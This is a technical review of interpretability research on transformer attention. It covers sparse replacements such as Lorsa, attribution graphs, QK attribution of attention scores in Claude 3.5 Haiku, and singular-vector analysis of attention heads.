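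Jermyn and colleagues clustered the features by their mixing weights and varied the number of clusters over many orders of magnitude. They expected two populations of clusters, but the sizes followed a smooth power law every time, with no gap between small clusters and large ones. OV dimension therefore seems to vary continuously. This complicates designing a substitute with heads of a fixed size, because some units will be split across heads and others may share one.

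Attention units may also span more than one layer. To investigate this, the researchers trained SAEs on value vectors, the content that heads can move, from layers 4 and 10, which have the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on all heads in layer 4, one on all heads in layer 10, and one on both layers together. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the other two combined for the same normalised error. They repeated the cluster analysis with the joint SAE and again found a power law.

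They call the joint SAE's advantage significant evidence that attention representations span layers. However, both sets of values come from the same residual stream at different depths. Much of what the stream contains at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10, and a joint dictionary can describe it once instead of twice. The joint SAE would have this advantage even if the two layers moved the shared information for unrelated reasons. The result is better evidence that the layers share content than that they share rules about where to move it.

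### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues returned to the idea of replacing the whole layer and got it to train. Their substitute, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, has thousands of heads per layer, and each one moves a single number. With $y_j$ again the normalised stream, a Lorsa head $h$ computes

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(w^h_v \cdot y_j\big), \qquad \hat o_i = \sum_{h \in \mathrm{Top}K_i} z^h_i\, w^h_o .$$

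The vector $w^h_v$ is the direction that the head reads at earlier positions, and $w^h_o$ is the direction it writes. At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's output. It includes no penalty on complexity because the single OV dimension and the limit of $K$ active heads already force the heads to be simple.

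He et al. wanted the queries and keys to be one-dimensional too, but the error rose sharply whenever they had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. To save parameters, each group of Lorsa heads shares one QK circuit, which makes the group almost the same as an ordinary head whose OV dimensions switch on and off separately.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
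| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Length of queries and keys | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, so it inherits nothing from the original layer except its inputs and its outputs as a training target. In one comparison it left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when training started from random queries and keys, and 11.2% when it started from the original ones. (An error of 11% of the variance is larger than it sounds, since the typical error vector is then about a third as long as the typical deviation of the output from its mean.)

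When the researchers kept the original QK weights fixed throughout training, the unexplained variance rose by about one percentage point, to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original QK weights don't contain. But the small rise also means that most of the output can be described with the original heads' patterns, one head at a time. This is in slight tension with the single-head baseline of Jermyn and colleagues, which needed two to four times as many active features. Both results can be right, because the Lorsa researchers compared error at a fixed number of active units, Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of units needed for a fixed error, and the models were different.

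He and colleagues also estimated how many of the original heads contribute to each Lorsa head. They expressed the output of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M as a combination of the original heads' outputs, then counted how many original heads they needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. By this count, about half of the Lorsa heads span more than one original head, but the paper's main text gives the share as about 25% without explaining the difference. Both figures describe the units Lorsa learned, which may not be the units the model uses.

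### What Lorsa heads do

Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of attention heads that researchers had already identified. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found heads for successors, acronyms, copy suppression and attending to the first token, along with separate induction heads for surnames, abbreviations and Italian text.

One Lorsa induction head is active only for the word "you". Its query side responds mainly to features for the current token, and its key side to features for "you" and for the token before it, often "with", "thank" or "do". This is the usual induction match, limited to one word. Two of the original induction heads in layer 5 contribute to it almost equally. If the OV dimension of units varies continuously, some of these narrow heads are probably fragments of a broader copying unit, which Lorsa has to split because each of its heads can write in only one direction.

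In Llama-3.1-8B, a family of Lorsa heads fetches the operands in simple arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One is active if the number lies between 27 and 43, one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads respond to the second number. One is active if it ends in 2, one if it lies between 55 and 99, and one if it lies between 38 and 63, which leaves only 62. A head's condition can change with the operation. The head for second operands ending in 2 is active in multiplication when the second operand is 2 or 12, and in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2.

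Other heads in this model attend from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He et al. suggest that these heads keep the topic available so that the model continues to predict suitable words.

To measure interpretability more systematically, they had GPT-4o describe a Lorsa head from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use that description to predict how active the head would be on other text. They did the same for SAE features, with 100 heads or features per layer. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. So Lorsa heads seem about as easy to describe as SAE features.

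Such scores are weak evidence that the units are real parts of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a critical analysis of the field, points out that SAEs trained on models with random weights score similarly to SAEs trained on real models. It also cites evidence that two SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features. The switching-off experiments that He and colleagues used to find heads for specific tasks are better evidence because they measure an effect on the model's behaviour, but they cover only a few heads.

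Lorsa also leaves much of the QK side unexplained. Its attention scores are still dot products of high-dimensional queries and keys, many heads share the same scores, and a softmax still turns them into weights. He et al. suspect that some units need several QK dimensions, since an induction head has to match many different previous tokens. They also tried and failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through queries and keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. Because Lorsa treats each layer separately, it would also miss a unit that spans several layers.

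Lorsa's errors are large on the same layers and tokens as those of an SAE trained on the same attention output, and the two sets of errors point in similar directions. Attention outputs appear to contain something that neither kind of dictionary captures well.

### Low-dimensional outputs and inactive features

Another problem was that most Lorsa heads and most features of attention-output SAEs were dead, meaning they were never active. Dictionaries for MLP outputs and the residual stream have far fewer dead features. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the small number of dimensions that attention outputs occupy.

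They collected 10 million activation vectors from each site and computed the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the collection (here $\sigma$ has nothing to do with normalisation), then

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Effective rank falls as singular values become less equal. It is 2 for two equal values, but 1.38 for two values with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several model families.

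The contrast was larger when measured by the effect on predictions. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the most important 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions prevented over 99% of the loss in predictive quality caused by removing the output entirely. Reaching the same threshold took 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

Much of the effect comes from the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions far more than others. Wang and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that attention superposition may be the cause. In a standard transformer, the head dimensions add up to exactly the width of the residual stream (32 heads of 128 dimensions make 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). If several heads write the same features, their outputs overlap and leave other directions nearly unused.

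Dictionary training usually starts with features pointing in random directions, so a large part of each feature lies in directions where attention writes almost nothing. Such a feature may never become active enough to be trained. Wang and colleagues found that sites with a lower effective rank had more dead features, so they projected the initial feature directions onto the dimensions that the attention output uses most.

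For an SAE with a million features on Llama-3.1-8B, combining this change with an optimiser suited to sparse updates reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. The same starting point also reduced the number of dead units in sparse replacement models, the family that includes Lorsa. This makes larger attention dictionaries practical, but it only helps describe what attention layers output and does not explain why heads attend where they do.

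### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders to build complete replacement models, in which transcoders replace the MLPs and Lorsa replaces the attention layers. The group introduced these models on 12 February 2026 in a post called "Bridging the Attention Gap", according to the news list of its software library, *Llamascopium*. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced on 21 April, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate graphs from these replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

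In the attribution graphs of these models, Lorsa heads are nodes alongside the transcoder features. A user can open a Lorsa node to see which earlier tokens its activity comes from. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each node also lists the features, and the pairs of query-side and key-side features, that contribute most to its attention (a form of QK attribution). For the "Aunt Sally" text, such a graph could in principle include the missing match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

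The word "complete" means that both kinds of layer have a sparse substitute, not that the substitutes are exact. Lorsa and the transcoders both leave errors, and a graph needs error nodes to match the original model on a prompt. Neither of the two Neuronpedia pages reports how much of the computation in Qwen3-1.7B error nodes account for. The figure of about 11% for Lorsa's unexplained variance comes from an earlier set-up and gives little idea of how errors build up over many layers.

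The two pages do not list what the graphs hold fixed either, but the equations limit the options. A Lorsa head's activity is a sum of values multiplied by attention weights, so a graph edge from an earlier feature to that head is linear only if those weights are held constant. The list of contributing features explains the attention scores separately, but the softmax still lies between the scores and the weights, and it makes positions compete. Nothing in these models replaces normalisation. Lorsa and transcoders both read the residual stream after normalisation, so linear edges between layers also require constant normalisation scales.

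The graphs are also large before pruning. The labels of the released dictionaries, such as Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, indicate about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active per token. If all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B use this setting, a ten-token prompt activates nearly 18,000 Lorsa heads, in addition to the transcoder features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests how to test such a model properly. It distinguishes reconstruction, which measures how closely each substitute matches the layer it replaces, from replacement, which measures how closely the model's predictions match the original's when all the substitutes run together. Replacement is the stricter test because each layer receives the accumulated errors of the layers before it. A sparse model that passed it could explain behaviour without corrections taken from the original, and interventions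 on it should have the same effects as interventions on the original. The paper applies the distinction to substitutes for MLPs. With Lorsa in the model, errors in attention patterns would count too, and a small error in an attention score can make a head attend to the wrong token.

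## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lorsa replaces a model's attention heads with simpler ones. Kamath and colleagues keep the original heads and explain each attention score using the features active at the two positions it relates. They developed the method to fill a gap in circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues use to build attribution graphs.

### What circuit tracing leaves out

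Circuit tracing freezes attention patterns, so its graphs don't explain why the model attends to "Sally", and they leave a similar gap for multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The model chose B, and the graph attributed this to features on the "B" token and on the tokens just after it. A model that had merely guessed B could have produced much the same graph. The researchers did find three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features mattered, but how they directed attention was still a conjecture.

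A graph can leave out almost all the influence of a word that mainly directs attention. In another test, a model had to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mostly through attention patterns.

Their usual checks couldn't have revealed this. To test a graph, they changed a feature in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions, but they kept the original attention patterns during the change. A direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass this test, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The test is therefore informative only for effects that travel through other features along the way.

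Freezing attention and normalisation is still common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats both as constants in its graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) does too, although whether a model attends to the right part of a retrieved document seems central to its subject.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Even with attention taken as given, the graphs capture only part of a model's computation. The replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer research model agreed with the original on about half of the test prompts. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher error, 21.7%, even though its dictionary was three times as large (30 million features) and 235 features were active per token.

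Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If $G$ is the matrix of these scaled weights, then

$$G + G^2 + G^3 + \dots = (I - G)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other node along paths of any length. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. For the replacement score, one traces influence back from the answer. Every path ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, and the score is the share that ends at a token.

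The replacement score is usually much lower, because errors enter at every step of a path. If each node received 10% of its input from error nodes, only 59% of the influence would remain after five steps.

| Graphs | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one example, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same example, cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
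| Zhuo and colleagues, average of 100 prompts, standard cross-layer recipe | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, same prompts, improved recipe | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last two rows come from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, who studied Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their improved recipe fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training distribute them among the layers. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, receive the most. About 38% of the influence on the answer still traces back to error nodes. (The rows from the two papers are not directly comparable, since the models and prompts differ.)

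Cross-layer transcoders have an advantage partly because their paths are shorter. For a prompt that asks which country has Copenhagen as its capital, a graph with separate transcoders contains a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges these into features of the first layer, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter. However, the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the merged graph omits it, so a higher score can come with a less faithful mechanism.

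Neither score measures whether a graph explains attention, because both use edges that take the attention patterns as given. A graph could score a perfect 1 on both without showing why a head attended to "Sally". Zhuo and colleagues also excluded prompts in which the next token had already appeared, which rules out the "Aunt Sally" text and similar texts.

Frozen normalisation scales may cause a separate problem. In the disturbance tests on the 18-layer model, the changes in the original and its local replacement diverged much more in size than in direction over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen scales are the cause, since only the original model can dampen a change by dividing by a larger scale.

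### A replication on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares circuit tracing with an earlier result. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Previous research had found MLP neurons that, for any starting year, suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on the model, reaching a token accuracy of 59% with 79 features active per token.

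The graph contained relevant features, several of which are active just before large numbers, but they were less tidy than the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promotes years after 60, whatever the starting year. Another contributes only for starting years from 6 to 14. A third favours small numbers, which is wrong for the task. Some of the features therefore look more like entries in a lookup table than a general rule.

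Part of the untidiness may arise because Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts might have removed irrelevant ones. The replication also analysed only features at the final position, in a task that relies heavily on MLPs. It is a fair test of what transcoders were built to do, but it provides no evidence about attention.

### From an attention score to a list of feature pairs

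Kamath and colleagues use features from SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer to expand an attention score into terms, one for each query-key pair of features. They call this method QK attribution and list the terms by size. With a hundred active features at each position, the list would have 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so the method is useful only if a few pairs account for most of the score.

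The SAEs describe the stream before normalisation, while the head reads the stream after it. Kamath and colleagues therefore pass each feature direction through a linearised version of the normalisation step. This must mean dividing by the recorded scale, because the gradient of RMSNorm removes the component along the stream, which would make the terms add up to zero instead of the attention score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to study features through the model's weights, and its sums also match the real scores only up to an approximation for normalisation.

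A model computes attention scores for every head and every pair of positions, and most of them have little to do with the behaviour under study. Head loadings identify the ones that matter. Suppose feature $s$ is active at position $j$ in one layer, and feature $t$ is active at position $i$ in the next. The attention part of the graph edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(f_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h f_s\big)\, A^h_{ij},$$

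where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activities of the two features, $f_s$ and $f_t$ are their directions, and the sum runs over the heads of the layer. Each term is the loading of one head. It is large if the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV circuit turns $f_s$ into something similar to $f_t$.

For instance, suppose both activities are 2 and two heads each have an OV factor of 0.5. The first head has an attention weight of 0.8, so its loading is 1.6. The second has a weight of 0.02, so its loading is 0.04. Researchers would look up the feature pairs behind the first head's attention score and ignore the second head.

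The formula works only if the edge runs through a single layer of heads, so the method needs SAEs at every layer. Kamath and colleagues tried multitoken transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, which also break up chains of heads, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

With SAEs, attributions through MLPs are no longer linear, because the original MLP stays in place between two features. Kamath and colleagues use gradients to estimate effects through it, but these estimates can be misleading. Suppose one feature contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and everything else contributes −1.5, for a total of 0.5. The gradient method attributes 2 units of output to the feature, but removing the feature lowers the output only from 0.5 to 0. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such edges may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt under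 study.

### Why the model attends to "Sally"

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". In the new graph, a small set of heads carries the edges from the "Sally" token to the second "Aunt". The QK attributions show that these heads combine two heuristics, attending to any name and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle.

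To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at the "Sally" token, but only where the selected heads used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features direct attention, because the content available for copying stayed the same.

They had to intervene on about 3–10% of the heads to get this result. They suspect a form of self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. Indeed, when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. A head that takes over only after an intervention carries none of the original edge, so head loadings can't identify it in advance.

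The explanation also has to cover how the "Sally" position came to hold information about "Aunt". Most edges between these two tokens connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads. In the usual description of induction, such heads attend to the previous token based on position. Here, the largest terms in the attention score pair "first name" features on the query side with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side.

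Position probably matters too, but Kamath and colleagues leave it out. If a text mentioned "Mr. Jones" and later "Aunt Sally", these terms alone would not make the head attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" more than to "Mr.", although it should attend to the nearer title.

A variant of the prompt shows that one attention score can contain several independent matches. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the words "Aunt Mary" lead the model to predict "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after Mary" features on the key side, and aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides interact with each other. The mixed pairs contribute little. With one row for each query-side feature and one column for each key-side feature, the contributions look roughly like

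$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers are invented. No single pair of query and key directions can produce this pattern, so the head must compare at least two kinds of information at once. Kamath and colleagues found further terms in the same score, including one that pairs the query-side bias with general name features, which gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to names. They call even this description a "dramatic oversimplification".

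### Choosing the right answer

For the question about World War II, the relevant heads again form a fairly small set. Their attention scores contain two main interactions, both with "correct answer" features on the key side. The first is with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The second is with query-side features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and it strengthens this tendency. The OV circuit then copies the label of the chosen answer.

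Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of answer B. In further experiments, they also added these features to the tokens of answer A or C. They consider the resulting changes in the model's answer to validate the mechanism.

Explaining why the model chose B means explaining why it preferred B to A and C, so a list of terms for B is only part of the answer. Subtracting the list for C from the list for B shows which terms favour B over C. This is practical with three options, but a long text has thousands of competing positions, and researchers would need the automatic search that Kamath and colleagues still lack.

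The method explains how the model finds the answer it has marked as correct, but not how it identifies 1945 as the correct answer in the first place. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features draw on features for 1945 in the context of the war's end and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the graph does not show the earlier steps.

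### Checking that a banana is yellow

Some heads transform what they find instead of copying it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big), a limited set of heads turns features for smallness into features for largeness. Weakening the query-side features for "opposite" made the model suggest synonyms such as "faible" instead. (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines an English antonym prompt in a GPT-2 retrained to attend sparsely.)

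The most surprising case concerns heads that check statements. The model answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the colour of a banana and then compare that with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from general noun features. These inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. However, a set of concordance heads carried them in the yellow case, while a different set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red case. An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this because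 it adds up the contributions of all heads.

The attention scores of the concordance and discordance heads depend on pairs of features, with a colour feature at the colour word and a banana feature at "banana". The yellow and banana pair raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the red and banana pair has the opposite effect. When concordance heads attend to "banana", they write "plausible property" into the residual stream, and when discordance heads do, they write "discordant statement".

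In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers strengthened one red feature and weakened one yellow feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of even a single head could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. One possible reason is that a statement has to match on several aspects, each checked by different concordance heads, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

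The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", features for numbers separated by 5 interact with the second operand. These interactions favour the concordance heads when the operand is 5 and the discordance heads when it is 6. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum first.

The interventions are strong evidence that these heads influence the answer. The evidence that the model doesn't compute the answer first is weaker, because the dictionaries miss part of each activation, and the missing part could contain a computed answer. The knowledge that bananas are yellow must also be stored somewhere. If it is in the QK weights, then matching "yellow" with "banana" is a way of looking up the colour without representing it as a separate feature.

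These examples show that QK attribution can recover mechanisms that an analysis with frozen attention patterns misses. However, they are a handful of short prompts, and Kamath and colleagues do not measure how often a short list of feature pairs is enough to explain an attention score.

### The same heads on ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues name heads by what they do on one prompt, but don't expect that to be all they do. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool that shows a head's attention across a large collection of texts and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

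The explanation of induction held up well. Besides heads that match exact tokens, Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that match looser properties. In a poem, one such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature responded to an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature responded to a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The aunt-or-uncle features in the "Aunt Sally" case therefore seem to belong to a common type of mechanism, in which the head matches features instead of tokens.

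Another head has several unrelated jobs. Earlier research had described it as measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which is tokenised as those two parts, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs.

A head doing several jobs does not by itself show attention superposition, because a head can write to many directions and later layers can separate its jobs. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are more cautious than the Lorsa researchers.

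The job involving years also shows how little a list of feature pairs may reveal about a head's general rule. For individual dates, the list pairs a feature for "1" with a feature for the other three digits, which suggests that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested this limit.

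A third head attends to items that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key projections, the cosine is −0.47, compared with about zero for foreign cities. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, and the foreign city gets more attention.

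This head's behaviour was much harder to recognise on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". The largest feature pair was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at "a", so this is a case of K-composition. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the other African countries, the median was 0.27. The explanation is convincing for this passage, but the head was also active in many passages that didn't fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what it does.

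They also point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Analysing one query-key pair at a time can't reveal such a rule. They do not know how often heads use such rules.

The head that selects the right answer in multiple-choice questions is also active on other kinds of text, and none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues also examined it on a sentiment classification task and on a dialogue between two speakers. In every case, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token, and the QK circuit paired a marker of relevant content with a sign that the model was about to use that content. But the features differed each time, and the multiple-choice feature on the query side never occurred together with the sentiment feature on the key side.

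An explanation by feature pairs would therefore need separate entries for multiple-choice questions, sentiment and dialogue, even though the head may treat them as the same thing. Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that various features for relevant content ended up nearby. These features are nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream but point in similar directions after the projection. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they have checked only a few examples and cannot yet describe the function precisely enough to test this guess.

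## Low-dimensional subspaces that account for where a head attends

Luger and colleagues found that a head's keys can bring different features close together, so a long list of feature pairs may describe only a few directions that matter to the head. Several groups have looked for those directions without starting from SAE features, by searching the head's weights, comparing its queries and keys on contrasting examples, or training dictionaries on attention itself.

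### Singular directions of a QK matrix

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices. For a head's matrix $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K / \sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$, it gives

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\mathrm{head}}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\mathrm{head}}} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot y_i)(v_k \cdot y_j).$$

The $u_k$ and $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors on the query side and key side respectively. The singular value $\sigma_k$ (not a normalisation scale here) determines how strongly the head responds when the query contains $u_k$ and the key contains $v_k$. Each $u_k$ interacts only with its matching $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 Small has queries and keys of length 64, so each score has only 64 terms, compared with thousands of feature pairs.

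Here is a small example with singular values 4 and 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the query-side vector is $(2, 1)$ and the key-side vector is $(1, 2)$, the score is 17. Multiplying entry by entry splits this into four terms, 6, 4, 1 and 6. The two matrices on the right contribute 18 and −1, so the first matrix's contribution alone is close to the full score.

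Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick used such directions, chosen by hand, in *Talking Heads* (2024) to study how heads communicate. In Pythia-160M, for instance, they found a head that influences a later one mainly through a single direction. Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) introduced a rule that chooses the directions separately for each score. The rule discards the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and keeps the rest. For example, if a score of 13 is made up of the terms 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four sum to −1, so the rule keeps only 9 and 5.

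Franco and Crovella applied the rule to GPT-2 Small on 256 prompts for IOI, the task of predicting which of two names comes next. They considered only heads that put more than half of their attention on one token, and excluded attention to the first token. The rule typically kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. The counts were similarly small on the first 21 tokens of 256 ordinary texts from The Pile.

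The number of terms depends on what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token mainly uses one, and a head that steers attention away from the repeated name consistently uses about six. A head that looks for duplicate tokens uses many, probably because it has to compare everything that distinguishes one token from another. Some heads use few terms because their inputs have large components along only a few of $M$'s directions, not because $M$ has only a few large singular values.

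Franco and Crovella also used the directions to find out which earlier heads had influenced a score. Most earlier heads write something that affects a later head's queries or keys, so a direct comparison gives a very noisy answer. Projecting their outputs onto the few directions that the rule kept makes a small number of heads stand out. Repeating this from head to head gives a graph, which they call a singular vector trace. About half of the heads in its most frequent edges belonged to the published IOI circuit, and these edges included 69% of the heads in that circuit. (The calculation uses the recorded normalisation scales, so it leaves the scales themselves unexplained.)

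To test the edges, they took an earlier head's output and subtracted the part that lay in the later head's chosen directions. This usually weakened the model's preference for the right name, while doubling that part usually strengthened it. The changes were tiny, and the stream before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so the effects are unlikely to have come from pushing the model into an unnatural state.

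### Singular vectors and features

An SVD always returns perpendicular directions, but the features a head uses need not be perpendicular. When two singular values are equal, the directions aren't unique. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 3s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere can be decomposed along any two perpendicular directions. Any match between singular vectors and features is therefore surprising.

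*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studied whether this alignment occurs in a toy model that learns its features and an attention head at the same time. The researchers trained the head to attend when one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The trained head had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. This was possible because the features that mattered to the head became perpendicular to the others. However, the researchers had given each pair a different strength, which avoids the problem of equal singular values.

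They also proved a result for a single pair. If the head should attend exactly when feature $x$ is in the query token and feature $y$ is in the key token, training gives a matrix with one nonzero singular value and the directions

$$u \propto G_X^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto G_Y^{-1} y,$$

where $G_X$ is the sum of $x_m x_m^{\top}$ over all query-side features $x_m$, and $G_Y$ is the same for the key side. The directions equal $x$ and $y$ if the features are spread evenly over the space, and come close if the features overlap only a little. Otherwise they tilt away from whatever overlaps with the features.

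The evidence from real models is less direct, since nobody knows their true features. The paper predicts that scores will be sparse if features align with singular directions, and reports that they are sparse in GPT-2 and Pythia. But scores would also be sparse if each feature were spread over two or three singular directions, which Franco and Crovella had considered more likely than a one-to-one match.

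### From scores to attention weights

The 2024 method explains a score, but positions compete in the softmax, so an attention weight depends on all the scores. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore set out to explain why a head attends to a certain token. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written into that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

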